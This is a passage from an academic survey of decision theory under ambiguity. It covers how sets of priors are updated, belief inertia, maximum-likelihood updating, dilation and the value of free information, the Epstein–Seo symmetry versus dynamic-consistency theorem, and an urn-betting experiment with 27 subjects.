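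Fixing s at 2 removes the stubborn priors, but the bettor can still fail to learn from the draws if, instead of seeing the balls herself, she relies on a helper who misreports one colour in a hundred. A prior with t very close to 0 puts nearly all its weight on urns with hardly any green balls. Seeing a green ball would rule out urns with no green, but a report of green might be a mistake, so under such a prior she can attribute it to the helper's error. However many reports of green she hears, some prior in the set still makes the next ball almost certainly yellow. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) gives general conditions under which predictions from near-ignorance priors stay as imprecise after the data as before.

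### Which priors to leave out

In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard (2013) uses inertia to argue that a person without evidence should not spread her beliefs over the whole interval from 0 to 1. In Rinard's example, an urn is either all green or exactly one tenth green, and nothing favours either possibility. Someone who started by giving the all-green urn a probability of one in a million would be nearly certain of it after a dozen green draws. But if her set of priors includes every starting value, the probability of the all-green urn still ranges from 0 to 1 after four billion green draws.

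Rinard also has an argument that doesn't involve learning. Suppose one urn is known to hold a million marbles, all green but one, and the contents of a second urn are unknown. One should be more confident of drawing green from the first urn. On the usual reading of sets of priors, this means every prior must give green a higher probability from the first urn than from the second. So every prior must give green from the second urn a probability below 0.999999, and the interval of these probabilities can't reach 1.

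Cutting off the extremes restores learning in the example with two possible urns. If every prior gives the all-green urn at least one chance in 100,000, ten green draws raise its lowest probability to 0.99999. The cut doesn't work when the urn could have any composition. The philosopher James Joyce had suggested that others might adopt it, together with a ban on priors that rule out a whole range of compositions. Vallinder (2018), in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, proves that this remedy fails. Suppose the chance of green must start between 0.1 and 0.9. A beta prior with a = 100 and b = 800 starts at 0.11 and reaches only 0.20 after 100 greens in a row. After any sample, each value between 0.1 and 0.9 is still the chance of green under some permitted prior. Vallinder mentions limiting the ratio of a to b as a possible remedy, but this fails for the same reason, because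 it limits where a prior starts but not how strong it is.

Joyce accepted inertia. On his view, someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias also has no settled opinion about how frequencies should change her expectations. This is a good defence of the vacuous model, but it is weak for the urn because the bettor knows that the balls are drawn with replacement from one urn. Under all her priors, a green draw can't make the next green less likely. The priors differ only in how much more likely it becomes.

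Vallinder argues more broadly against the principle that a person's set must include every prior compatible with her evidence. Before any evidence arrives, this principle excludes almost no priors, and Vallinder argues that inertia would then affect nearly every proposition that the evidence doesn't settle outright. To avoid this, one must either allow people some freedom in choosing their starting set or add something to the theory, such as weights that measure how well the evidence supports each prior.

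Bradley takes the first option and caps s. Any cap makes learning possible while leaving the starting range for green at 0 to 1, so the extreme starting values were not what prevented learning. Clinton Castro and Casey Hart had objected that leaving out any prior consistent with the evidence is arbitrary. Bradley replies that the cap can express an attitude to epistemic risk. For instance, a person might require that one green draw raise the lowest chance of green to at least 1/3, which caps s at 2. This explains why people may reasonably differ in their caps, but it also means that the bettor's choice after one draw depends on her attitude to epistemic risk as well as what she knows about the urn.

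One can also let s vary within limits. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) finds that with s = 2 the model learns too fast about kinds of event that have not yet occurred. In the urn, ten yellows in a row would then lower the highest chance of green from 1 to 0.17. The paper's alternative sets bounds on both t and s. If t lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and s between 2 and 10, five greens in ten draws give a range of 0.40 to 0.60, and ten greens in ten give 0.65 to 0.95. The second range is wider because the sample conflicts with what the bettor expected. If s were fixed, the two ranges would have the same width.

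### Keeping only the priors that predicted the sample

Under maximum-likelihood updating, the bettor keeps only the priors that gave the observed sample the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to them. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) introduced this rule for sets of priors in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*. They connected it with a way of deriving the bettor's preferences after a sample from her preferences before it, in which she compares two acts as if she would have received the best prize after any other sample. Pires describes this as the disappointment of a pessimist. The two approaches coincide for people whose preferences can be represented both by a set of priors and by a non-additive measure of likelihood.

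The table gives the chance of green on the next draw under each rule. It includes the limiting priors where maximum likelihood requires them. "All priors" means every distribution over compositions from 0 to 1.

| Sample | Single uniform prior | s = 2, every prior updated | s = 2, maximum likelihood | All priors, every prior updated | All priors, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One green | 0.67 | 0.33 to 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
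| One green, one yellow | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Seven greens in ten | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.75 | 0.69 | 0 to 1 | 0.70 |

Maximum-likelihood updating avoids the reversal here, since a bettor who uses it backs the observed colour after one draw, as she planned. If the set contains all priors, she expects the observed share of green to continue, as in classical statistics. But a single green ball then takes her from knowing nothing to being certain that the next ball will be green, and she would stake almost the whole value of the prize on it. For small samples, this seems as bad a fault as inertia.

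Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity Aversion under Maximum Likelihood Updating*, finds another odd consequence. Each of two urns holds one black ball, one white ball and a third that is either black or white. A fair coin decided the colour of the third ball in the risky urn, and nobody knows how the third ball in the ambiguous urn was chosen. A maxmin bettor who thinks that ball could have any probability of being black values a bet on black at 1/2 for the risky urn and 1/3 for the ambiguous urn. She then sees one black ball drawn from each urn and put back.

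Heyen uses a milder form of the rule, which keeps every prior that assigned the sample at least 4/5 of the highest probability any prior assigned it. The table shows what a bet on black from the ambiguous urn is worth to three bettors. The third treats that urn like the risky one, so her row also gives the value of the same bet on the risky urn.

| Probability that the third ball is black | Before the draw | After black, every prior updated | After black, Heyen's rule |
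|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.583 |
| Anything from 1/4 to 3/4 | 0.417 | 0.467 | 0.524 |
| 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.556 |

The bettor with the widest set was at first the most reluctant to bet on the ambiguous urn and is now the most willing. She also prefers it to the risky urn, although both gave the same result. She is still averse to ambiguity, in that she judges the bet by the worst prior she has kept. But her set included priors that made it nearly certain that the third ball was black, and these predicted the draw so well that she dropped the others. The bettor with the narrower set had no priors this extreme and so kept some that were less favourable to black.

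The switch happens because one bettor's set of priors can contain another's before the draw but not afterwards. Prior-by-prior updating never allows this. Inconsistency over time isn't the cause, since Heyen works within a recursive model that keeps choices consistent. In this example, any cut-off below 3/4 would have prevented the switch, but Heyen proves that for every positive cut-off, some other urn and sample produce a switch.

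*Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2019) proposes shrinking the whole set towards the priors that predicted best, by an amount that depends on the person. This is a compromise between prior-by-prior updating, which doesn't shrink the set, and maximum likelihood, which shrinks it completely. In Heyen's example, a bettor with the widest set who shrinks it exactly halfway is indifferent between the urns after the black draws. If she shrinks it further, she prefers the ambiguous one. *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* presents a different model, in which a person has one benchmark prior at a time and uses the likelihoods to revise it within a set of plausible priors. She would never take the known 0.49 bet, because she bases each choice on a single prior.

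### Would she refuse to look?

For an expected utility maximizer, free information is never harmful. I. J. Good proved this in 1967, and Bradley and Steele (2016) explain why in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*. The information lets her pick the best act for each case instead of a single act that is best on average, so her average result can't be lower. For example, a bettor with a uniform prior who bets on the next ball wins half the time without a sample and two thirds of the time if she sees one draw first.

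For the maxmin bettor with s = 2 who updates every prior, seeing one draw has no value, because she takes the known bet with or without it. Seeing two draws leads her to GKKY and raises the value of her position from 0.49 to 0.663. With the uniform prior, the first draw is valuable and the second adds nothing.

She may even prefer not to see a ball before she chooses a bet. Suppose that she can choose between the known bet and a bet that the first two balls will match. If she has to choose before any draw, she takes the bet on a match, which is worth 0.667. If she sees the first ball before choosing, the bet on a match becomes a bet that the second ball will have the same colour. That bet is worth 1/3 whichever colour she has seen, so she takes the known bet. If she foresees this, she will refuse a free look at the first ball, and would give up as much as 0.177 in her chance of winning to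 avoid it.

Bradley and Steele give an example of the same kind. Two urns hold ten marbles each, with ten black and ten white in total. A coin toss determines which urn a marble will come from, and a bet on black gains 3 or loses 1. If the bettor doesn't know which urn was chosen, black has a chance of exactly one half and the bet is worth 1. If she learns which urn it is, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, so the worst case is a loss of 1 and a maxmin bettor declines. She learns nothing about the urn's contents from its name, yet she would pay any amount below 1 not to hear it. This widening of a probability, whatever the news is, is called dilation.

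Bradley and Steele consider it irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, but they don't think imprecise beliefs are at fault. They prefer a more permissive rule, which allows any option unless another is better under every prior, and they prove that it never requires such a payment. This rule allows our bettor to back green after a green draw, so she can follow the copying rule. But it also allows her to take the known bet whichever colour is drawn, which is a plan that copying beats under every prior.

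One can also defend the maxmin bettor's refusal to look as a sensible precaution. If she could commit to a rule in advance, looking could never lower the value of her position, because she could always choose a rule that ignores the sample. With the match bet on offer, she could look at the first ball and still be sure of 0.667. She refuses because she expects to abandon a good plan once she sees the ball, and not looking is her only way to keep to it.

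## The conflict between symmetry, consistency over time and ambiguity

When s = 2, a maxmin bettor who updates prior by prior plans to copy the observed colour but then takes the known bet. Maximum-likelihood updating avoids this reversal. But if her set of priors contains every distribution over compositions from 0.3 to 0.7, no updating rule can make all her later choices consistent with her earlier ones, as long as she ignores what she would have received after the other colour. We can see why from four of the betting rules.

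| Rule | Bet after green | Bet after yellow | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GY | green | yellow | 0.500 |
| KY | known bet | yellow | 0.433 |
| GK | green | known bet | 0.433 |
| KK | known bet | known bet | 0.490 |

She prefers GY to KY, so if she would bet on yellow after a yellow draw, she wants to bet on green after a green draw. She also prefers KK to GK, so if she would take the known bet after a yellow draw, she wants to take it after a green draw too. Consequentialism requires her to make the same choice after a green draw in both cases. If she bets on green, dynamic consistency requires GK to be at least as good as KK beforehand, which contradicts her second preference. If she takes the known bet, it requires KY to be at least as good as GY, which contradicts her first.

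### The theorem

Epstein and Seo (2010), in *Symmetry or Dynamic Consistency?*, prove that almost every bettor who satisfies Symmetry and is averse to ambiguity faces a conflict of this kind. They consider a finite number of draws and a bettor who has preferences before the first draw and after every possible sample. They assume that:

- Her preferences before the first draw satisfy Symmetry.
- Her preferences after a sample satisfy consequentialism.
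- Her preferences are dynamically consistent. If she finds one act at least as good as another after every possible next draw, she also does so before that draw, and her earlier preference is strict if any of the later ones is.
- Her preferences are continuous, and the payoff on every sequence can matter to her.

Her preferences must then be additive across sequences. For two draws, this means that she ranks acts by a sum

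V(f) = v₁(f(gg)) + v₂(f(gy)) + v₃(f(yg)) + v₄(f(yy)),

in which each payoff contributes separately. The theorem doesn't assume maxmin or any other formula, and it doesn't assume a particular updating rule.

The requirement that every sequence can matter is weak, but the theorem fails without it. Suppose a maxmin bettor is certain that the urn holds only one colour, and her probabilities that it is green range from 0.3 to 0.7. The first draw reveals the colour of every ball, so she never has to revise a plan. She satisfies Symmetry, consequentialism and dynamic consistency, and she is averse to ambiguity about the colour. The theorem doesn't apply to her because payoffs on gy and yg never affect her choices.

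### The proof for two draws

The proof uses separable sets of sequences. A set is separable if the ranking of any two acts that pay the same outside it does not depend on what they pay there. In the example with four rules, {gg, gy} is not separable, because the bettor's ranking of the bet on green and the known bet after a first green draw depends on her payoffs after a first yellow draw.

1. Under consequentialism, only the payoffs on gg and gy matter after a green draw. Dynamic consistency carries the resulting ranking back to the time before the draw, so {gg, gy} is separable. The same argument applies to {yg, yy}.
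2. Symmetry lets us swap the two draws, which makes {gg, yg} and {gy, yy} separable as well.
3. The sets {gg, gy} and {gg, yg} overlap, and neither contains the other. The economist Terence Gorman proved in 1968 that when two separable sets overlap in this way, their intersection, their union, what remains of each without the other, and the two remainders together are all separable. Here these are {gg}, {gg, gy, yg}, {gy}, {yg} and {gy, yg}.
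4. Exchanging the colours shows that {yy} and {gy, yg, yy} are separable too. Gorman's theorem, applied to {gg, gy, yg} and {gy, yg, yy}, adds {gg, yy}. Applied to {gg, gy} and {gy, yg, yy}, it adds {gg, yg, yy}, and the last set of three follows in the same way.
5. Every set of sequences is now separable. A theorem of Gérard Debreu from 1960 then gives the additive formula.

Step 2 relies on Symmetry. The bettor never learns the second colour before the first, so consistency over time alone places no condition on {gg, yg}. Under Symmetry, she ranks acts as though she might have learned the colours in the other order.

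A maxmin bettor whose ranking of acts is additive must maximize expected utility. A maxmin ranking doesn't change if she adds the same amount to every payoff or multiplies every payoff by the same positive number. An additive ranking has both properties only if each v is linear. Her utility is then a weighted sum of payoffs, and the weights are a single probability measure.

### How much ambiguity additivity excludes

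Epstein and Seo say that additivity rules out ambiguity, because they take ambiguity to be about how payoffs in different states complement one another. One bettor from an earlier section is a test case for this claim. She treats all sequences as equally likely and averages the square roots of her chances of winning. Her preferences are additive and satisfy all the theorem's conditions, yet she takes the known bet both before and after a draw, as an ambiguity-averse person might.

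Her example is not an attractive way out, because she prefers the known bet to copying even though copying wins more often at every composition. In *De Finetti meets Ellsberg*, Epstein and Seo point out another oddity. Suppose an additive bettor prefers a half-half mixture of "green then yellow" (gy) and "yellow then green" (yg) to either bet alone. She then prefers payoffs of ½ and ½ on these two sequences to payoffs of 1 and 0. A bet on green on the first draw differs from a half-half mixture of bets on green on the first and second draws only on the same two sequences, with the same payoffs, so she must prefer that mixture too. This makes sense if she suspects that exactly one draw is the odd one out, but not if she has no idea how the draws might differ.

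Epstein and Seo acknowledge that the theorem could be read as an argument for de Finetti's model, since Symmetry and dynamic consistency both appeal to people who want to choose rationally. They reject this reading because they think a theory meant to guide someone with poor information shouldn't require more confidence than she has. In *De Finetti meets Ellsberg*, they write that "one can't have everything". A bettor who keeps her aversion to ambiguity has to relax Symmetry, dynamic consistency or consequentialism.

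### Giving up Symmetry

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, keep consistency over time by restricting the set of priors. For two draws, a prior consists of three numbers:

- a, the chance that the first ball is green;
- b, the chance of green on the second draw after a green ball;
- c, the chance of green on the second draw after a yellow ball.

A set of priors is rectangular if it contains every combination of the values it allows for a, b and c. A maxmin bettor with such a set can work backwards. She finds an act's lowest value after green and its lowest value after yellow, then uses these to find the worst value of a. The set contains the prior that combines these worst cases, so she gets the same answer as she would by minimising over whole priors. Epstein and Schneider prove that a person who is maxmin at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when her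 set is rectangular and she applies Bayes' rule to each prior.

Any set of priors sits inside a smallest rectangular one, which allows the same values of a, b and c but combines them freely. If the composition is some p between 0.3 and 0.7 and stays fixed, then a, b and c are all equal to p. In the rectangular set, each of them can be anywhere in that range, whatever the others are. Copying wins with chance

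ab + (1 − a)(1 − c),

which falls to 0.3 when b = 0.3 and c = 0.7. The bettor now guards against an urn that turns mostly yellow after a green draw and mostly green after a yellow one.

Her choices are now consistent. A bet on green after green is worth 0.3, copying is worth 0.3 in advance, and she plans to take the known bet and then takes it. She no longer refuses a free look at the first ball, because she no longer has a good plan to protect. But she gets this consistency by rejecting the copying rule from the start, although copying wins at least half the time at every composition she thinks possible.

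The larger set describes a painter who colours each grey ball as it comes up, knowing the earlier colours but not the later balls. Copying then has a guaranteed chance of 0.3, compared with 0.18 when the painter sees all the balls first. A painter who works in order also treats the draws differently from one another. The rule GK is worth 0.357 to the bettor, but its reordering, in which she looks at the second ball and bets on the first, is worth only 0.296, so her preferences violate Symmetry.

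Knox (2003), in *Foundations for Learning How to Invest when Returns are Uncertain*, explains the problem for draws with replacement from a two-colour urn. A prior is exchangeable only if "green then yellow" is as likely as "yellow then green":

a(1 − b) = (1 − a)c.

The equation fixes each of these numbers given the other two, unless the bettor is certain that the urn has a single colour. But in a rectangular set the numbers vary separately. If every prior in the set is exchangeable, each number therefore has only one possible value, so the set contains a single prior for the two draws.

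Making a set rectangular can also make known chances ambiguous. Epstein and Schneider discuss the urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, where a maxmin bettor planned to bet on black but then bet on red. The bettor thinks that between 15 and 45 balls are black, and she will learn whether the ball drawn is yellow before she learns its exact colour. In the smallest rectangular set, the chance of red ranges from 0.2 to 0.556, although she knows it is one third. The value of a bet on "black or yellow" falls from 0.667 to 0.444, below the 0.5 for a bet on "red or yellow", so the usual preference between them reverses. Epstein and Schneider conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings. Knox objects that such a bettor would pay to exchange a bet on red for a lottery with a known one-third chance of the same prize.

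#### Where the recursive model fits

Epstein and Schneider defend rectangular sets by distinguishing the laws a person thinks possible from the set of priors that represents her preferences. The second set also reflects how she reasons, including her habit of working backwards from later choices. This is a fair account of someone who can't commit to a plan. If the bettor with p between 0.3 and 0.7 knows she will take the known bet after either colour, she is right not to count on copying. But if she can commit, the account describes her poorly, because the value of 0.3 doesn't match any urn she thinks possible.

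The model is more convincing when the odds can change. In one of Epstein and Schneider's examples, an ambiguous random walk moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up is always between (1 − κ)/2 and (1 + κ)/2, where κ measures the ambiguity, and the person knows nothing about how it varies within that range. A rectangular set represents this directly. Their companion paper, *IID* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003), shows that the recursive model can distinguish identical experiments from merely indistinguishable ones.

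In a 2007 model of learning, Epstein and Schneider also let a person discard laws that explain the past poorly. Suppose the bettor keeps only compositions that make the observed draw at least 0.8 times as likely as the best-fitting composition does. After green, she keeps p from 0.56 to 0.7, so green is worth 0.56 and she bets on it. Working backwards, she values copying at 0.56 too, and so follows the plan she prefers. Her valuation of copying is now consistent over time, but it has gone from too low, at 0.3, to too high, because copying wins only half the time if the urn is evenly split.

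Other models of ambiguity need their own version of rectangularity. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2023), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, study a person who learns which of two events has occurred and still faces uncertainty within each. She can satisfy consequentialism and dynamic consistency if there is no ambiguity about which event will occur, or if none remains afterwards. Otherwise φ must have the form

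φ(z) = −k·exp(−γz) + c, with k and γ positive,

and her ranking of acts after an event must not depend on how likely the event was. The smooth bettor with a square-root φ, who thinks p is either 0.3 or 0.7, fails these conditions. Siniscalchi (2011) finds a counterpart of rectangularity for a model that starts from one baseline prior and adjusts the values of acts for ambiguity. That model applies standard Bayesian updating to the baseline.

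Epstein and Seo offer a different reason to give up Symmetry. People may care when they learn the outcome. Suppose heads is very likely and two tosses take place a week apart. Someone who bets on "tails then heads" will probably know after the first toss that she has lost, while someone who bets on "heads then tails" will probably have to wait another week. A person who dislikes suspense may prefer the first bet, even if her evidence about the two tosses is the same.

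They build a recursive model on this idea. The bettor satisfies Symmetry for acts whose outcomes she would learn all at once, and her two sets of preferences are the same for acts that depend only on the next draw. Dynamic consistency then determines how she values all other acts. The reason is good for tosses a week apart, but it hardly applies when someone draws two balls from an urn within a minute.

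### Consistency only for bets on later draws

A second response keeps Symmetry but requires less consistency over time. Epstein and Seo proposed it in 2010 for the single-prior model, in which the bettor has one prior over intervals of chances. Their weak dynamic consistency has the same form as the full condition but covers only acts that depend on draws after the sample. The bettor therefore learns from the sample and bets only on later draws, as a government does when it studies how a policy worked in some countries before choosing it for another.

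Suppose the bettor's preferences fit the single-prior model before and after each draw and satisfy consequentialism. Epstein and Seo's Theorem 6.1 shows that they also satisfy weak dynamic consistency exactly when she revises her prior μ over intervals by Bayes' rule:

μ(J after s) = μ(J) × L(s | J) / L(s).

Here s is the new draw, L(s | J) is a likelihood she assigns to s if J is the right interval, and L(s) is the average of L(s | J) over the intervals.

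One direction of the proof follows from Bayes' rule. If the bettor weights an act's later values by L(s) and adds them up, the sum is its earlier value, so an act that is better after every draw was also better before the draw. The other direction resembles John Harsanyi's theorem about social choice, with the bettor's preferences after each possible draw in place of different people's preferences. If the earlier utility respects every ranking on which all the later utilities agree, it must be a weighted average of those later utilities.

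An interval doesn't determine a likelihood, since any chance in J could have produced the draw. In *De Finetti meets Ellsberg*, Epstein and Seo add the assumption that the order of past draws doesn't matter, and have the bettor average over the interval. If a sample of n draws contains k greens,

L(sample | J) = ∫ qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dλ(q),

where λ is a probability measure on J that may differ from person to person. The bettor updates like a Bayesian but chooses like a maxmin bettor.

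#### What a large sample teaches her

She learns about the interval but never about the variation within it. Suppose she thinks [0.4, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.7] equally likely and averages uniformly over each, and half of a very long series of draws is green. That share fits both intervals, so she can't rule out either. Epstein and Seo give a formula for two intervals with the same midpoint. If the narrower has half-width δ and prior probability m, and the wider has half-width δ′, the narrower one's probability approaches

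1 / [1 + ((1 − m)/m) × (δ/δ′)].

Here this is 1/(1 + ½) = 2/3. The narrower interval gains because its predictions are concentrated around shares like the one she observed. The value of a bet on green rises only from 0.35 to 0.367, so she keeps taking the known bet.

This lack of progress is reasonable if each draw depends on something new that she doesn't understand, but the model doesn't impose it on everyone. If her prior gives some weight to a single chance that applies to every draw, and the draws follow it, she becomes certain of that chance in the long run. If her possible intervals don't overlap, the probability she gives the right one also approaches 1 on almost every sequence its likelihood allows.

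#### Betting rules escape the condition

The payoff from copying depends on the observed ball as well as the next one, so weak dynamic consistency doesn't apply to it. Suppose the bettor thinks [0.15, 0.45] and [0.55, 0.85] equally likely. Within either interval, every draw favours the same colour by at least 5 percentage points, so copying is worth at least

½ + 2 × 0.05² = 0.505.

She prefers copying to the known bet in advance.

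Then she sees a green ball. With uniform averaging, green has likelihood 0.3 under the lower interval and 0.7 under the upper one, so these are also the intervals' new probabilities. A bet on green is worth

0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.43.

She takes the known bet, and by the same reasoning she would have taken it after a yellow draw. The table shows how many green draws in a row she needs before she bets on green.

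| Greens observed | Probability of the upper interval | Value of a bet on green |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.430 |
| 2 | 0.836 | 0.484 |
| 3 | 0.914 | 0.516 |

Averaging differently wouldn't make her prefer to follow the copying rule. At the extreme, she could give green a likelihood of 0.15 under the lower interval and 0.85 under the upper one. A bet on green would then be worth exactly 0.49 after one green ball, which only makes her indifferent.

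Her choices satisfy weak dynamic consistency. A bet on green on the second draw is worth 0.43 after green and 0.27 after yellow, and its value in advance, 0.35, is the average of the two. But she can't justify in advance a plan to take the known bet whichever colour is drawn first, when copying is available.

The condition is also weak because, as Epstein and Seo note, even an expected utility maximizer can satisfy it with a likelihood unrelated to her prior beliefs about the draws. Suppose she thinks p is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. She could treat a green ball as evidence for p = 0.3, giving green a likelihood of 0.7 there and 0.3 at p = 0.7. Her bets on later draws would still satisfy the condition. But she would bet on yellow after green and green after yellow, and by her own earlier beliefs she would win only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent if she bet on the colour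 just drawn.

Weak dynamic consistency therefore suits a person who receives a sample, chooses once, and never had to compare whole rules beforehand. It is too weak for someone deciding how to respond to a sample she has not yet seen.

### Keeping to the rule chosen in advance

The remaining condition is consequentialism. A bettor who drops it can prefer in advance to copy, and then back the observed colour because that was her plan. Hanany and Klibanoff (2008), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, characterise updating rules that work this way for a wide class of ambiguity-averse preferences. Under these rules, a person's preferences after an event can depend on the plan she chose and the options she had when she chose it.

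For the smooth model, they propose a rule that modifies Bayes' rule. After an event E, the weight on a law P is proportional to

μ(P) × P(E) × φ′(EU of the plan under P) / φ′(EU of the plan under P, given E),

where φ′ is the slope of φ. If φ is linear, the last two factors cancel and Bayes' rule remains. If φ is concave, its slope is lower where expected utility is higher. So the rule favours laws under which the plan looks better after the news than it did before.

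Hanany and Klibanoff illustrate their rule with the urn of 30 red balls. The bettor thinks there are either 20 or 40 black balls, with equal chances, and her φ(x) is −exp(−x). She learns that the ball is not yellow. Bayes' rule gives the urn with 20 black balls a probability of 0.417. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, the probability is 0.459 if she first chose red over black, and 0.376 if she first chose "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". In each case, their rule gives more weight than Bayes' rule to the urn that favours her earlier choice, and she keeps to that choice. Under Bayes' rule, she would switch from red to black in the first case.

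Knox describes a simpler procedure for maxmin. The person finds the least favourable prior when she makes her plan, then updates only that prior by Bayes' rule. If p lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the least favourable composition for copying is p = 0.5. After a green draw she therefore values green at 0.5 and bets on it.

#### The case for keeping to the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff argue that no other way of updating does better by the bettor's preferences before the first draw. This kind of updating raises the value of her position from 0.49 to 0.50 for the bettor with p between 0.3 and 0.7, and from 0.49 to 0.667 for the bettor who uses the imprecise beta model with s = 2.

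Epstein and Seo point out in *De Finetti meets Ellsberg* that classical statistics offers a precedent. A frequentist judges a procedure by how it performs over all the data that might have come up, including data that did not. The guarantee that copying wins at least half the time also depends on averaging over all the draws that might have come up.

#### The case against

Savochkin and colleagues compare violations of consequentialism to framing effects, in which irrelevant details of presentation change a person's choice. The four rules at the start of this section provide an example. Two people with the same priors have both seen a green ball, and each chooses between betting on green and taking the known bet. The same things can still happen to both, and they differ only in what they would have done after a yellow ball. The one who would have bet on yellow now bets on green, while the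 one who would have had to take the known bet now chooses it.

The reply is that the missing outcome was part of a hedge. Knox, following the economist Mark Machina, argues that consequentialism loses its appeal once a person gives up the Independence axiom, because the value of each part of her plan can then depend on the other parts. This seems right for someone who made a plan, since she accepted the risk after green in exchange for protection after yellow. A person has the same reason to abide by Raiffa's coin after it lands.

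Knox's proposal is less helpful to someone who first hears of the bet after the green ball has appeared. It would have her go back to the start and rank the options with her full set of priors. But she must then decide what she would have received after yellow, and there may be no fact about that. If she imagines she would have received a bet on yellow, she should now bet on green, but if she imagines she would have received the known bet, she should take the known bet now. The starting point can also be arbitrary, because someone who has already seen earlier draws must decide how far back to go.

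If the bettor chose a rule beforehand and someone shakes the urn between draws, keeping to the plan is still the most defensible option. Giving up Symmetry would mean ignoring what she knows about the urn, and weak dynamic consistency does not ensure that she keeps to the rule she chose.

### Does the conflict depend on what the bettor expects to learn?

Hill (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that the dilemma rests on a hidden assumption. Consistency over time concerns a person's plans for contingencies, so only the contingencies she actually foresees count. But theorists usually test her preferences against a decision tree they drew themselves.

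Hill's example of an investor awaiting the results of a drug trial has the same structure as the urn with 30 red balls. The bettor prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" beforehand, but would prefer red to black on hearing that the ball is not yellow. If she expects to hear only whether it is yellow, she is inconsistent. But suppose she thinks she may hear nothing, in which case she would still prefer "black or yellow". Her preferences then differ between two contingencies she foresees, so dynamic consistency doesn't determine what she should prefer now. Hill gives a full set of priors for such an investor, who expects with probability 2/3 to hear nothing, and shows that her preferences are dynamically consistent in this sense.

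Hill also proves that if a person is consistent in this sense and knows exactly which set of events she will learn about, her set of priors must be rectangular for those events. So if her set isn't rectangular, she and the theorist have different trees in mind. This answers the usual objection to Ellsberg's choices well, since Ellsberg never told anyone to expect partial news about the ball.

The conflict remains for repeated draws. If the experimenter announces that the bettor will see the first ball before the second draw, she knows what she will learn, and Hill's result then requires her set of priors to be rectangular. If she also satisfies Symmetry and every sequence can matter to her, Epstein and Seo's theorem implies that she maximizes expected utility.

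The same difficulty affects Hill's account of free information. In that account, choosing to look can change a person's set of priors, because it changes what she expects to learn. Hill shows that information is never harmful, whatever the options, if and only if the set she would have after choosing to look lies inside the set she would have after declining. When this condition fails, Hill interprets looking as making her lose some other information that she had expected.

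Suppose the bettor with p between 0.3 and 0.7 can choose between the known bet and a bet that the first two balls match. Without looking, she values the match at 0.5. If she decides to look and her set of priors expands to the smallest rectangular set containing it, she values the match at 0.3 and takes the known bet. Looking therefore lowers the value of her position by 0.01, yet she does not seem to lose any information by seeing the first ball. To meet Hill's condition, her new set would have to be rectangular and contain only exchangeable priors. By Knox's equation, such a set contains only one prior for the two draws, so she would have to give up her ambiguity about the draws to welcome the free look under every menu.

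## Experiments on bets placed after observed draws

Hanany and Klibanoff's bettor bets on the colour she observed because she planned to. A bettor who updates every prior may make the same plan but abandon it after the draw. An experimenter can avoid having to decide whether the plan or the later bet counts by asking subjects for their whole betting rule before anyone draws a ball. Kuzmics and colleagues did this in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, a University of Graz working paper, and two thirds of their subjects chose a dominated rule.

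### The decision-rule experiment

The sessions took place at Washington University in St. Louis in April and May 2018 and lasted about 45 minutes. Four of the 31 students served as monitors and drew the balls, and the other 27 placed bets. They received $5 for turning up and another $10 if they won.

In the only treatment, the experimenters displayed 49 white and 51 red balls in clear tubes and poured them into Box A. They said only that Box B held 100 balls, each green or yellow, and that anyone could inspect both boxes afterwards. Each subject then indicated on a screen whether she would bet on white (the known bet), green or yellow for each of the four possible samples of two balls from Box B.

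The table shows what the 27 subjects chose. The last two columns give each rule's lowest chance of winning across all urn compositions and its chance of winning under a uniform prior.

| Rule (bets after gg, gy, yg, yy) | Subjects | Dominated | Lowest chance | Chance under uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GKKY | 13 | yes | 0.495 | 0.663 |
| GGGY | 5 | no | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| KKKK | 3 | yes | 0.490 | 0.490 |
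| GGYY | 2 | no | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| KKKY | 1 | yes | 0.473 | 0.577 |
| GYKK | 1 | yes | 0.490 | 0.578 |
| GYGY | 1 | no | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| GGGG | 1 | no | 0 | 0.500 |

Only three subjects (11 per cent) took the known bet after every sample. With so few subjects, the exact 95 per cent interval for the true share is wide, from about 2 to 29 per cent. By far the most popular rule was GKKY, under which subjects take the known bet only after a mixed sample. Eighteen subjects (67 per cent, with an interval from 46 to 83 per cent) chose dominated rules. Two subjects always copied the first draw (GGYY), and one always copied the second (GYGY).

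Most of these dominated choices cost very little. Choosing GKKY instead of GGYY costs at most five cents in expected winnings. GGGY is undominated, but if a third of the balls are green, it wins 48 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for GKKY. A cautious person who had thought only of GGGY and GKKY would have good reason to choose GKKY, even though it is dominated. The five subjects who chose KKKK, KKKY or GYKK gave up much more. Under a uniform prior, their choices lowered their chance of winning by between 9 and 18 percentage points, or roughly $0.90 to $1.80 in expected winnings.

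### Which models the choices contradict

Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that no monotone model can explain the 18 dominated choices. They count as monotone maxmin, the smooth model and the others named earlier, along with Choquet expected utility, which replaces probabilities with a non-additive measure, and two more general families of ambiguity-averse preferences. They do not estimate or compare these models. A single dominated choice contradicts all of them, including expected utility. Models that give up monotonicity, such as those of Kyoungwon Seo and of Shaowei Ke and Qi Zhang, are not ruled out.

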